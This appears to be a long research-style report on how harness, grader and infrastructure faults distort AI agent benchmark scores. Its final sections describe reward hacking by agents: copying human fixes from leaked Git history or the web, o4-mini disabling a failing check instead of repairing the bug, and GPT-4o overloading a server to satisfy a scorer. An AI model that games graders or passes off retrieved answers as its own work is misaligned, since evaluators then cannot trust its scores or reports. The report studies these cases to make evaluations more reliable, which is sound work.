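ToolRegistry's *result management* describes a library that combines the two approaches. It first tries to prune structured data so that the result stays valid. If pruning can't make the result fit, the library cuts the text, by default from the middle, and the documentation warns that the result may then no longer parse. So even if most transcripts of an agent that uses this library contain valid JSON, the largest results may not be valid.

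Developers can test for most of these failures without a model. Sehgal and colleagues point out that the failures in their pipeline are mechanical, so automated tests can catch them whenever somebody changes the code. A developer could pass a long sample result through the cutter and check that the output parses and still has every field. Such a test takes almost no effort, but it covers only the results the developer thought to include. A sample with short lists, for example, would not reveal the fault in the original cutter.

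### Produced and delivered output

The kernel-trace study depends on the distinction between produced output, which is everything a tool returned, and delivered output, which is the part that reached the model. Many harnesses save only the delivered output, so their transcripts accurately record what the model read but don't show what else the tool returned.

Such a record may contain signs of a loss. Every cut in the kernel-trace runs broke the JSON, so a scanner that parsed each result would have flagged all 3,827 cuts. But it could not have shown that one field arrived in 4.7% of calls and the field next to it in 99.3%, because calculating those rates requires knowing how often each field was present before truncation. It also could not have counted the 128 records missing from the production result. A person reading the same transcript would have seen an agent that failed to mention the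 evidence, and could reasonably have blamed the model.

*Harness or Model?* (2026) describes a test that lowered the limit on tool output from 100,000 to 30,000 bytes. The archive kept only previews of up to 2,000 characters, so an inspection of 7,989 stored results could not establish whether the lower limit had ever shortened anything. The paper therefore calls the test inconclusive and withdraws an earlier conclusion that truncation did not explain the pattern under study.

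When a tool always gives the same output for the same input, an evaluator can recover what it produced by running it again. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* did this for all 11,007 simulator calls its agents made. For each run with a numerical answer, it then checked whether the agent's simulation produced the correct value, whether that value appeared in anything the agent read, and whether the agent gave it as the answer.

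For GPT-5.2, the loss occurred in the last two steps, seeing the correct value and answering correctly. When the report appeared directly in the tool result, the agent saw the correct value in 96.6% of the runs that had produced it, and answered correctly in 95.3% of those. With the table of contents, these rates were 90.7% and 82.4%. Overall, about 92% of the correct values led to a correct answer when the report appeared directly, compared with about 75% with the table of contents.

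Much of this loss came from what the agents chose to read. With the table of contents, GPT-5.2 opened no part of the simulator's report in about 60% of runs, and usually read an extra file that it had asked the simulator to write, which gave the same values with more digits. In one run by GPT-5.1, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the agent's own file gave 2.75065. The agent dropped the last digits instead of rounding, and chose the wrong option, 2.750. Judged by its final answer alone, the run would have looked like a failed simulation.

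This check was fairly reliable. The researchers compared the rerun output with the stored report in 5,009 runs. The two were identical in 4,971, and the rest differed only in line order. The researchers also read 58 runs by hand and agreed with the automatic labels in 52. Because the method matches numbers, it can count another quantity with the same value as the answer.

Rerunning works only if the input still exists and the tool behaves as it did before. A stored kernel trace meets the first condition because its events do not change. A command that reads the current state of a live server does not, because it would return a different result a week later. For tools like that, the harness has to save the output the tool produced, or at least its length, during the run.

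## Scores that changed when the test was repaired

The kernel-trace study followed one agent through one fault. But evaluators mostly use benchmarks to compare models, and a fault present in every model's run can still favour one model because it has a working habit that happens to avoid the fault, not because it is more capable.

### A nine-point lead on a data-analysis test

Marius Buleandra works on Anthropic's Applied AI team, which helps other teams improve their agents and tests. When Buleandra tested a newer model in the role of a data analyst, it scored nine points higher than its predecessor, according to Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*. The lead looked large enough to report to Anthropic's research team as a real gain, but Buleandra opened the transcripts before sending the result.

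The newer model tended to add LIMIT clauses to its SQL database queries. A LIMIT clause caps the number of rows a query returns, so `SELECT * FROM orders LIMIT 20` returns at most 20 orders, however large the table is. This is normally a sensible way to keep a query manageable, but in this test it also helped the model avoid a defect in the harness. After Buleandra repaired the defect, much of the model's lead disappeared.

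Arize sells software for monitoring and testing agents, and its undated article builds on a talk that Buleandra gave at Arize Observe. The article does not describe the defect, name the models or give the number of questions they answered, and it includes no scores from after the repair. Some of the lead may have been real. A LIMIT clause mainly shortens results, so the defect probably affected large results, which the harness could have cut, lost or taken too long to fetch, but this is a guess.

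An invented example with the same nine-point gap shows how such a fault could work. Two equally able models answer 200 questions about a shop's database, and each would get 140 right in a working harness. This harness returns an empty table and no error message whenever a query returns more than 1,000 rows. Of those 140 questions, 40 concern tables with more than 1,000 rows.

Both models begin by querying the table. The older one usually requests every row, receives nothing and answers that the shop had no orders. The newer one usually requests the first 20 rows, gets the column names from them and then writes a query that adds up the orders by month. That query returns 12 rows, which arrive intact.

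| Invented figures | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in a sound harness | 140 | 140 |
| Of these, questions on large tables | 40 | 40 |
| Large tables first viewed with a LIMIT clause | 10 | 28 |
| Correct answers lost to the fault | 30 | 12 |
| Reported score | 110 of 200 (55%) | 128 of 200 (64%) |
| Score after the repair | 140 of 200 (70%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |

The fault is the same for both models, but the rate of false failures (a in the misgrading formula) is 21% for the older one and 9% for the newer one.

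More data would not remove the error, as with the cut kernel traces. With 200 questions, a nine-point gap is just small enough to be chance. With 2,000, the same gap would be far too large to be chance, and the evaluator would be more confident in a lead that does not exist. Arize also warns that a model can get lucky consistently, which makes the effect look durable until somebody examines the mechanism.

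Since Buleandra was looking for evidence of a more capable model, the points that came from avoiding the defect were an artifact.

### From 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, initially scored 42%. Anthropic reports that one of its researchers then found several faults in the test. After repairs and a change of scaffold, the same model scored 95%.

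The grader wrongly rejected 96.12 when it expected 96.124991…, a difference of about 0.005%. Some instructions were also ambiguous, and some tasks involved chance, so nobody could have reproduced their recorded results exactly by rerunning the code. Each of these problems can cause false failures. Replacing the scaffold with a less constrained one is a different kind of change, because the original 42% may have been a partly fair score for Opus 4.5 with its first scaffold.

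Anthropic gives only the combined effect, but Kirgis and colleagues report that overly strict intervals for numerical answers led to a 17% underestimate of Opus 4.5's accuracy. They do not say whether this means percentage points or a share of the corrected score. With the new scaffold and the old grading, Opus 4.5 would have scored 78% under the first reading and 79% under the second. Strict grading therefore accounts for 17 or 16 of the 53 points, and the new scaffold and the other repairs account for the remaining 36 or 37.

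This inference assumes that the 17% refers to runs with the new scaffold. If it refers to runs with the old one, looser grading would have raised the 42% to between 51% and 59%, and other causes would account for the remaining 36 to 44 points. On any of these readings, strict grading explains at most about a third of the rise.

Separating the effect of the new scaffold from that of the new grading requires four scores, one for each combination of old or new scaffold and old or new grading. An evaluator can compare the graders by running both on the same stored answers, but comparing the scaffolds requires new runs. The two effects can also depend on each other. A more lenient grader does not help a run in which the scaffold prevented the agent from producing a number, so the grading repair may raise the score more with the better scaffold.

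The 95% is not comparable with another model's score from the old scaffold and grader. Even giving every model the same scaffold may not make the comparison fair. Kirgis and colleagues note that AI companies increasingly optimise their models for particular closed-source scaffolds, so a model that fails with an open-source scaffold may succeed with its maker's own. These repairs address only false failures, but CORE-Bench's task files have also exposed answers, which can cause false passes.

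### A model penalised for following instructions

METR, a nonprofit research group, summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent should succeed half the time. Many of the tasks come from HCAST, which METR uses to test agents on technical work such as programming and cybersecurity.

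Several tasks in METR's benchmark told agents to reach a stated score, but the grading required them to exceed it. According to Anthropic, this penalised Claude for following the instructions, while models that ignored the stated goal scored better. Unlike the test involving LIMIT clauses, these tasks did not reward a good habit. In an invented example, the task is to reduce a program's database calls from 90 to 20. One agent stops at 20 and another continues to 18. Both have done what the task asked, but only the second passes.

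Citing a 2025 post by METR on X, Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug in HCAST caused a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is probably the same fault, although they do not describe the bug and Anthropic gives no figure. METR's list of updates to its time horizons has no entry for the correction. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which revised the set of tasks, says only that scoring errors were among the reasons for changing or removing some tasks.

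Kirgis and colleagues also leave open whether the 16% is relative or in percentage points. A time horizon is a length of time, so a percentage error in it has to be relative. Points would make sense only if the figure referred to the share of runs passed, and the difference between the two readings is large. In the formula that METR (2026) published in a note on its modelling assumptions, the chance of success on a task of length t works out as

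1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, chosen here for simplicity, a horizon that is 16% too low corresponds to a success rate of 46% where the true rate is 50%. A success rate that is 16 points too low, 34% instead of 50%, would cut the estimated horizon almost in half.

METR first put Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 113 minutes, in autumn 2025, and listed it at 122 minutes in January 2026. If the later figure includes the correction, the estimate rose by only 8%, which is hard to reconcile with the original having been half the true value. The 16% is therefore very likely relative. It is unclear why the two published estimates differ by 8% rather than 16%. The 16% may refer to a different measure, or other changes may have offset part of the correction.

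An error of this size hardly matters when judging one model alone. METR (2026) warned in January that its error bars have historically been a factor of about two in each direction, and that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because the models' results on the tasks are correlated, but a fault that penalises only some models doesn't cancel out. In the January list, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes, 13% longer than Sonnet 4.5's, so a 16% error affecting only one of them could have reversed their order.

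Other corrections also affected models unequally. In March 2026 METR removed a mistaken penalty term from its statistical fit, which lowered time-horizon estimates by up to 20% for recent models and by less for older ones. The January revision of the tasks had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Opus 4.5's by only 11%, but METR added 73 tasks at the same time, so repairs to faulty tasks can explain only part of these increases.

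A horizon of about two hours is now out of date. In May 2026 METR added a notice that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and in November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the abilities of public models as getting harder to measure. Scoring decisions can now change an estimate far more than the HCAST bug did. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if attempts it classed as cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

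### Comparing transcripts, then running the test again

Buleandra found the LIMIT habit by reading the two models' transcripts side by side. Arize recommends tools that align two runs by their tool calls and errors, to show where the runs diverge and whether the grader applied the same standard to both. A question that one model passed and the other failed is a natural place to start.

In the shop example, a reader would soon find a question on which both models began by querying the same table, but the newer model received 20 rows and the older one received none. The table therefore can't be empty. The older model's transcript doesn't show this on its own because it contains only the output the harness delivered, but the newer model's transcript includes some of the missing rows. If both models had asked for the whole table, both would have received nothing, and comparing them would not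 have exposed the fault.

Side-by-side reading can thus establish that a fault exists and that the two models met it at different rates, but it is much less reliable for estimating how many points each model lost to it. Suppose that 20 of the 60 questions each model would have got wrong anyway also concern large tables, and that the older model receives an empty table on 15 of them and the newer model on 6. A reader will then find 45 failed runs with an empty table for the older model and 18 for the newer one. If the reader counts all of these as passes, the scores rise to 155 and 146, and the older model appears better even though the two are equally good. The adjusted scores are wrong because many of the affected runs would have failed without the fault, as with the crashed containers in Terminal-Bench.

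Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to avoid causal claims from transcripts unless they have an experiment, or something close to one. The simplest experiment is to repair the harness, change nothing else and run both models again. In the example, each then scores 140. If only the older model were run again, it would score 140 against the newer model's 128, a false lead of six points in the other direction. An evaluator could also leave the fault in place and tell the older model to use LIMIT clauses. If the gap closed, the habit would probably explain it.

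A rerun also introduces chance variation. When METR moved to different evaluation software, it tested five models on the same tasks in both systems. Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes and Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270, so the ratio between them shrank from 2.4 to 1.6. But when METR compared the results task by task, it found a statistically significant difference for only two of the five models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. The changes for the two Claude models may be due to chance. Evaluators who repair a harness should therefore run each question several times before and after the repair, and compare the results question by question.

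If only the grader is at fault, regrading the stored results avoids this noise. For the tasks with a stated score, METR could pass every run that reached exactly that score, without rerunning any model. Regrading can't correct results from a harness that returned empty tables, because the older model never received the data it needed to answer.

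## A harness comparison with time limits, failed infrastructure and missing records

Evaluators also compare scaffolds by keeping the model fixed and changing the software around it, and faults can distort these comparisons in the same way. Arjmandi's 2026 study *Harness or Model?* made such a comparison and describes in detail what went wrong in its own setup.

### Two models, each under two scaffolds

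Companies that sell models also supply scaffolds tuned to them, and developers often assume that these solve more tasks than general-purpose scaffolds. Arjmandi tested this assumption by running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each under its maker's scaffold and under deepagents, which works with models from many companies.

The tasks came from a private collection of 256: 179 changes to one organisation's software and 77 programming-contest problems published after the models' documented training data ended. Both models first attempted all 256 under their makers' scaffolds. Arjmandi then chose 80 tasks for the main experiment, including all 24 on which the two models' results had differed. The four main combinations ran twice on each task, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 each ran once per task, under deepagents only. Of the 800 planned runs, 792 received a grade.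 The grader ran hidden tests on each agent's patch, the changes it had made to the code.

Neither model did clearly better with one scaffold than with the other. Opus 4.8's pass rate was 48.8% with Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% with deepagents, a difference of −1.25 points with a 95% interval from −10.0 to +7.5. GPT-5.5's was 55.6% with OpenAI's scaffold and 54.4% with deepagents, a difference of +1.25 points with an interval from −4.4 to +6.9. The intervals come from resampling the 80 tasks 10,000 times and recalculating the difference each time. They are wide enough that either scaffold could be several points better.

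The average for Opus 4.8 also combines two opposite results. With Anthropic's scaffold, it did 9.0 points worse on the 61 software tasks and 23.7 points better on the 19 contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, so a new experiment would have to confirm it. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models under three open-source scaffolds and likewise found modest differences of 0 to 8 points, although tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

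### Correct patches in runs that hit the time limit

The harness stopped any run that reached 1,200 seconds. An August 2026 manuscript of the study described these cut-off runs as failures by design. In September, Arjmandi compared the reason each run had ended with its grade and found that the grader had tested whatever patch existed when the harness stopped the agent. Of the 81 graded runs that hit the limit, 22 had passed.

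| Model and scaffold | Graded runs | Passed | Stopped at the limit | Stopped and passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, Anthropic's | 159 | 78 | 1 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8, deepagents | 160 | 80 | 32 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5, OpenAI's | 160 | 87 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, deepagents | 160 | 86 | 7 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, deepagents | 80 | 35 | 12 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, deepagents | 73 | 14 | 29 | 5 |
| Total | 792 | 380 | 81 | 22 |

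The 792 graded runs include these 22. In every row, the graded total is the sum of the runs that finished, those that hit the time limit and those that ended in an agent error. For Opus 4.8 with deepagents, that is 126 + 32 + 2 = 160. The overall pass rate is therefore 380 of 792, or 48.0%. If the 22 count as failures, it falls to 358 of 792, or 45.2%.

The 2.8-point drop comes entirely from deepagents. Opus 4.8 would fall from 50.0% to 43.1% under deepagents and stay the same under Anthropic's scaffold, which would go from 1.25 points behind to about 5.6 points ahead. For GPT-5.5, counting all 160 runs on each side, the lead of the maker's scaffold would grow from 0.6 to 3.1 points. Intervals as wide as the originals would still include zero for both models, but both point estimates would now favour the makers' scaffolds.

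As with the memory limits on Terminal-Bench, how to grade the 22 depends on what the test is meant to measure. They are passes if it measures the ability to write a correct patch, but failures for a user who waits for the agent to finish. Deepagents is in fact slower. With Opus 4.8, its median finished run took 596 seconds, compared with 392 for Anthropic's scaffold. Arjmandi recommends reporting the pass rate together with how runs ended and how long they took.

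Other benchmarks use different rules for runs that reach the time limit. *TML-Bench* (2026), which tests data-science agents, marks a run as timed out if it exceeds its budget, even when a finished submission file exists. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) stops runs after five hours and grades whatever files they have produced. Only 3.8% of its runs reached the limit, and they scored 20.7 out of 100 on average, compared with 33.2 for the rest. Giving them zero instead would lower the overall mean by about 0.8 points. The mean for the OpenClaw scaffold, which reached the limit in 5.7% of its runs, would fall by 1.2 points. The mean for OpenHands would not change, because its few timed-out runs already scored zero.

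The other 59 stopped runs in Arjmandi's study are harder to judge. Some of those agents might have succeeded with more time, and others were probably making no progress. The archive also doesn't show when the 22 good patches became correct. An agent could have spent the last ten minutes rechecking finished work, or made the edit that fixed the patch just before the end. If the harness saved a copy of the patch every minute, an evaluator could grade the copies afterwards to find out.

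Evaluators can use existing runs to test the effect of a shorter time limit. *AlphaDiana* (2026) rescored the same attempts under 17 lower limits, counting correct answers as failures if the attempt ran past the limit. This method suits questions where the answer comes at the end, but it would be too strict for patches, which may be correct long before the agent stops. Rescoring also can't show what agents would have achieved with more time. The measured time includes delays at the model provider, so slow responses can turn a pass into a failure. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, though it has not measured the effect.

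### Exhausted credit, dead processes and a full disk

During the first pass through the 256 tasks, Arjmandi's OpenAI account ran out of credit and 72 consecutive GPT-5.5 runs failed. The harness classified them as agent errors, which count as failed runs. They were easy to find because each contained a message that no credit remained. Arjmandi relabelled them as infrastructure failures and reran them.

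GPT-5.5 eventually passed 58.2% of the 256 tasks. If the 72 affected tasks were typical, leaving the errors in place would have lowered the pass rate to about 42%. The errors would also have distorted the selection of the 80 tasks, because many of the false failures would have looked like disagreements between the two models.

The same procedure covered runs in which the process running the agent died without a message. In the main experiment it recovered 71 runs, 33 after an interruption halfway through and 38 later. These include both credit failures and silent deaths, which the study doesn't count separately. Some silent deaths were caused by a lack of memory and stopped after Arjmandi doubled the virtual machines' memory from 4 to 8 GiB. Another 13, under Anthropic's scaffold, happened with 8 GiB and remain unexplained.

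Rerunning is clearly right when the experimenter's credit has run out. The case is weaker for a silent death, because the agent may have caused the crash by starting a program that uses too much memory, and a rerun would then give it a second chance. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, instead count every failure, whether the agent or the infrastructure caused it, because leaving runs out can inflate a score. Seven of Arjmandi's eight ungraded runs were DeepSeek's, and leaving them out raises its pass rate from 17.5% of planned runs to 19.2% of graded ones.

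Another fault arose during grading, after the agents had finished. The first round produced 85 grader errors and 29 timeouts, and Arjmandi traced both to a full disk on the grading computer. The errors were obvious, but the timeouts could easily have been mistaken for bad patches, because a timeout can also mean that the agent wrote a program that never ends. The harness had saved every patch, so Arjmandi could clear the disk and regrade all 114 without rerunning any agents. The second round had no grader errors. If the 114 had stayed on record as failures, and they were typical runs, the overall pass rate would have been about 7 percentage points too low.

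### Tokens counted twice

One fault made the cost figures wrong but didn't change any grades. Anthropic's software reports new input tokens separately from cached ones, which are cheaper because the model has already processed them. The harness therefore added the two to get the total. But deepagents reports a total that already includes cached tokens, so the harness counted them twice. For a run with 1,000 input tokens, of which 950 involved the cache, it recorded 1,950.

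A second error, in the prices for cached text, compounded the first. The recorded cost of Opus 4.8 under deepagents was $3,129, and the corrected estimate is $406. In the August manuscript, the cost per solved task was 2.6 times as high under deepagents as under the maker's scaffold for Opus 4.8, and 1.8 times as high for GPT-5.5. Arjmandi withdrew both ratios in September and replaced them with 1.3 to 1.6 for Opus 4.8 and 1.2 for GPT-5.5.

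The inflated costs also triggered a spending limit, which stopped the experiment after 502 recorded runs. By then the harness had booked about $3,200 to the Anthropic and OpenAI accounts, but their balances had fallen by only about $870. The pass rates of the four main combinations were roughly 5 points higher at that point than at the end, possibly because the slow runs were still missing. If the experiment had not resumed, the accounting error would have led to incorrect reported pass rates.

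Account balances were the only outside check on the corrected costs. On the OpenAI account, the estimate and the balance agreed to within 4%. On the Anthropic account, 25 to 29% of the money spent had no matching record, probably because 58 runs had ended before reporting their usage. Depending on how that money was split between the two scaffolds, deepagents could have cost from 0.7 to 2.3 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's scaffold, so it is unclear which scaffold was cheaper with Opus 4.8.

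### A truncation test without a record of truncation

After the main experiment, Arjmandi investigated why deepagents used so many tokens. Long tool output was a possible cause, so Arjmandi lowered the scaffold's output limit from 100,000 bytes to 30,000, closer to what the makers' scaffolds allow. Arjmandi then reran 12 of the software tasks, once with each model.

The August manuscript concluded that truncation was not the explanation, because costs, token counts and the share of cached tokens had barely changed. The cached share had stayed at 48%, but that figure came from the double counting, and the true share was well above 90%. The corrected costs are too uncertain to show whether truncation was the explanation. The lower limit could have changed the cost of a run by anything from −19% to +6% for Opus 4.8, and from −20% to +53% for GPT-5.5. The test also ran on a different day, with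 8 agents at a time instead of 12.

Even with better cost data, the comparison would have failed, because the archive contains only the 2,000-character previews described earlier. Suppose three commands print 1,500, 20,000 and 60,000 bytes. The model receives the first two outputs in full under either limit, but it receives less of the third under the new, lower limit. In the archive, the second and third both appear as 2,000-character previews, so a reader can't tell which one the new limit cut.

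If none of the 12 tasks produced an output above 30,000 bytes, both versions of the scaffold behaved identically and their costs should be similar. If many outputs were longer than that, similar costs would be evidence against the idea that truncation matters. The first possibility is plausible because the median output in the coding runs Kumar examined was under 300 tokens, and 30,000 bytes of English text is about 7,500 tokens.

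An experiment on a limit must therefore record each time the limit applies. Arjmandi recommends storing, for every tool call, the length of the original output and whether the scaffold shortened it. These two values take up little space, so they can be stored even when the full output is too large to keep. An evaluator could then report, for example, that the lower limit had applied to 40 results in 9 of the 12 tasks. Lengths from earlier runs are even more useful before the experiment, because they show which tasks have outputs long enough to be worth testing. The same study did record when its time limit applied, so anyone can count the 81 stopped runs and look up their grades.

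### Memory and time on Terminal-Bench

Anthropic's experiment with the memory available to agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 counted infrastructure errors at every setting, a record the truncation test lacked. Anthropic began the experiment after finding that its scores did not match the public leaderboard and that up to 6% of its tasks were failing for reasons mostly unrelated to the model.

The cause was that two systems enforced the same recommendation differently. A container has one setting for the memory reserved for it and another for the level of use at which the system shuts it down. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, which left no room for short peaks in memory use. The company hosting the leaderboard's containers allowed such peaks. The pass rate rose by 6 percentage points from the strictest setting to no cap, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

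The effect depends on how much memory the tasks need. On 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten runs each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises benchmark makers to specify both settings, far enough apart to absorb short peaks but close enough that scores at the two levels differ only by chance. It also advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard leads below 3 points unless the agents ran under matching conditions.

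Published scores often do not meet that condition. Gupta and colleagues ran 13 closed models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with and without its memory and time limits. Removing the limits raised pass rates by roughly 5 to 10%. Most companies publish results obtained with the limits, but the results for Alibaba's Qwen models come from runs without them. A table that includes both kinds of results therefore gives Qwen an advantage unrelated to the model.

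The benchmark's maintainers have since used Anthropic's method to set new limits. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench gives agents eight hours for each task, and leading models now rarely run out of time. The maintainers also use version numbers to indicate what evaluators must redo after a repair. A change in the first number means they must run the agents again, a change in the second means regrading is enough, and a change in the third means old results still stand. Under that scheme, the results affected by Arjmandi's full disk would need regrading, while those affected by the exhausted credit would need new runs.

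Benchmark faults can change agents' scores without much changing their ranking. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but left their ranking almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would be an identical order. The original ranking is therefore still some guide to which agent is best, though neighbouring agents can change places at that correlation.

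### A gap of 24 points between scaffolds

Arjmandi's near-zero averages contrast with the results in *Harness-Bench* by Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), who call scaffolds "harnesses". They ran six scaffolds with eight models on 106 office, data and programming tasks (5,088 runs), plus 106 runs of OpenAI's Codex with its own model, for a total of 5,194. Averaged over all eight models, the best of the six scaffolds, NanoBot, scored 76.2 out of 100, and the worst, OpenClaw, scored 52.4.

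Part of this score comes from a language model's rating of how well each agent worked, which the benchmark multiplies by the share of the task completed. But the ratings explain little of the gap, since completion alone was 81.6% for NanoBot and 60.0% for OpenClaw. Each combination ran only once per task, so the data don't directly measure chance variation, although each scaffold's average covers 848 runs. The two studies also compared different things, since Arjmandi tested coding tools on code, while Yao and colleagues tested general assistants in close to their default configuration.

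They also searched the failed runs for recurring symptoms. The most common, in 36.4% of failures, was output that broke the required format, such as malformed JSON or a missing row. In 24.6%, the agent did not recover from a tool error. Neither symptom shows whether the agent or the evaluation was at fault. A format error, for example, can occur because the agent ignored clear instructions or because the grader required a format that was unclear, though people had reviewed these tasks to check that they were solvable.

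Results from a later version of the benchmark suggest that the 24-point gap was not a lasting property of the scaffolds. That version covered 274 general tasks, ten models and seven scaffolds. NanoBot had the lowest average in all eight task groups, and OpenClaw was close to the leaders. The tasks, models and scoring had all changed, so the reversal has many possible causes.

The later data also show that an average over models can hide large differences between scaffolds. For eight of the ten models, OpenCode and Goose scored within about 3 points of each other. OpenCode scored about 7 points higher with Google's Gemma 4 and 39 points higher with Qwen3.8. The transcripts suggest a likely cause of the Qwen3.8 gap. Under Goose, the model used an image-reading tool on ordinary text files 273 times, across 153 tasks. In one run it noted this mistake in its reasoning, but made the same call again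 and scored zero, while the run under OpenCode scored 0.92 out of 1.

But the wrong tool cannot be the whole explanation. DeepSeek Pro made the same kind of mistake under Goose almost as often, with 28 cases in a sample of 80 runs against 35 for Qwen3.8, yet it scored only about 3 points lower than under OpenCode. Qwen3.8 also recovered from 40 of the 41 tool errors in its sample. The number of requests to the model may be a better clue. Qwen3.8's median run made 5 under Goose and 15 under OpenCode, so many of the Goose runs must have ended very early, and the next step is to check why.

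## Passing runs that had found the answer

Most of the faults described so far caused good work to be marked as failing. A test environment can also cause false passes by leaving the answer where the agent can find it. The agent then submits correct work, and only the transcript shows where the agent got it.

### Later commits in SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified consists of bugs that people have already repaired. Software projects record their changes with Git, a program that stores each change as a commit. Each task starts from the commit just before the repair. According to Epoch AI, the agent receives "what a repository maintainer would see", namely the code at that point and a description of the bug.

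In 2025, users of the benchmark discovered that the task containers still held commits from after the starting point. These sometimes included the human-written fix, and an agent that searched the project's history could find it. In one run on the testing tool pytest, the agent wrote that later versions had already fixed the bug and that it needed to apply the same fix.

The maintainers' code for removing later commits had missed some, so they corrected it and issued new containers. They said the leak had affected a tiny fraction of runs, an estimate based on a quick preliminary search because they had no automatic way of checking old runs. They also said they had not noticed the leak earlier because only recent models used it.

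The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched its own SWE-bench transcripts for the same behaviour. In some runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 opened later commits, but never the one that fixed the bug it was working on. This fits the maintainers' estimate, at least for models of that period.

Fixing the original benchmark left the leak in copies and offshoots already in use. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found it in SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers other programming languages. The software that built its containers removed later commits from Python projects, but for other projects it only removed the link to the online repository and left the local history in place. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a successor designed to be harder to game, cites a 2026 report of agents exploiting Git history in SWE-Bench Pro.

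More than a year after the first report, *Maco-RL* (2026) described a model that found the fix for a SWE-bench task in the commit history of the web framework Django. In other coding environments, the paper's models copied the missing code from build folders and a second copy of the source, which removing later commits would not have prevented.

### What the leak added to scores

*Claw-SWE-Bench* ran eight models on the 300 Multilingual tasks before and after removing the later commits. No model scored higher afterwards. Opus 4.7 fell by 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash by 2.0. Each model ran only once per condition, so a drop of 2 points could easily be chance. But if removing the commits had made no difference, each model would have been about as likely to rise as to fall, and the chance of none of the eight rising would have been roughly 1 in 256. On SWE-Bench Pro, Gupta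 and colleagues found that the leak raised the pass rates of affected models by up to 6.9%.

The largest figures come from the company behind the coding tool Cursor. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit of 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, done by a language model that was not told which runs had passed. The agent had found the fix on the public web in 57% of the runs and in the local history in 9%. Of the runs that passed, 63% had retrieved the fix. When Jain's team removed the history and blocked most of the internet, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

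Closing the leaks lowered the pass rate by only 14 points, although 63% of the passes had relied on a retrieved repair, probably because Opus 4.8 could have written the repair itself in about three quarters of those cases. Of every 100 runs, about 87 originally passed, 55 with a retrieved repair and 32 without. With the leaks closed, 73 passed. If the 32 passed again, so did 41 of the other 55.

All 55 are still false passes, but marking them as failures would give a score of 32%, less than half of what the model achieves when it has to solve the tasks itself. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) uses a rule of this kind for agents whose settings cannot block two Git commands that display history. It changes a pass to a fail if either command appears in the transcript. The rule is consistent and easy to apply, but it would also fail a run like those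 of Opus 4, in which the agent read some history and never saw the repair. Rerunning the task with the leak closed gives a better estimate of the model's ability.

The leaks also changed how the models ranked. In Jain's results for SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, ranked ninth of 18 configurations with the leaks open and last with them closed. On SWE-Bench Pro, its score fell 20.7 points when the leaks were closed, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Cursor has a commercial interest in these findings because it recommends private benchmarks such as its own CursorBench, but it published a result that hurt its own model. The drops combine the effects of closing off the history and the web, and may include some harm from blocking legitimate pages.

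*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) notes that blocking only web search or only project history is insufficient, because the same repair can be found through either.

### CAISI's search of its old transcripts

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report CAISI's wider search for false passes. They define cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the test is meant to measure and how it works in practice. They call it solution contamination when the agent finds information that reveals the answer, and grader gaming when the agent satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the intended task.

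| Benchmark | What the agents did | Successes detected | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a newer version of the code | o3: 2 | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without a general repair | o4-mini: 5 | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Caused the required effect without using the specified security flaw | Several models | 4.8% |

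These shares are averages over all the models, so they don't show how concentrated the cases were. Five models attempted 498 SWE-bench tasks each, so o4-mini's five cases are 0.2% of all the transcripts but 1% of its own, enough to raise its score by one percentage point. In one case, the task was to repair a bug that made an internal check fail, and o4-mini disabled the check instead.

CVE-Bench has a much higher share because a few of its 15 tasks had loopholes that several models found. One task required the agent to make a server unresponsive by exploiting a particular flaw. GPT-4o overloaded the server with data instead, and the scorer recorded a success because it checked only whether the server was still responding.

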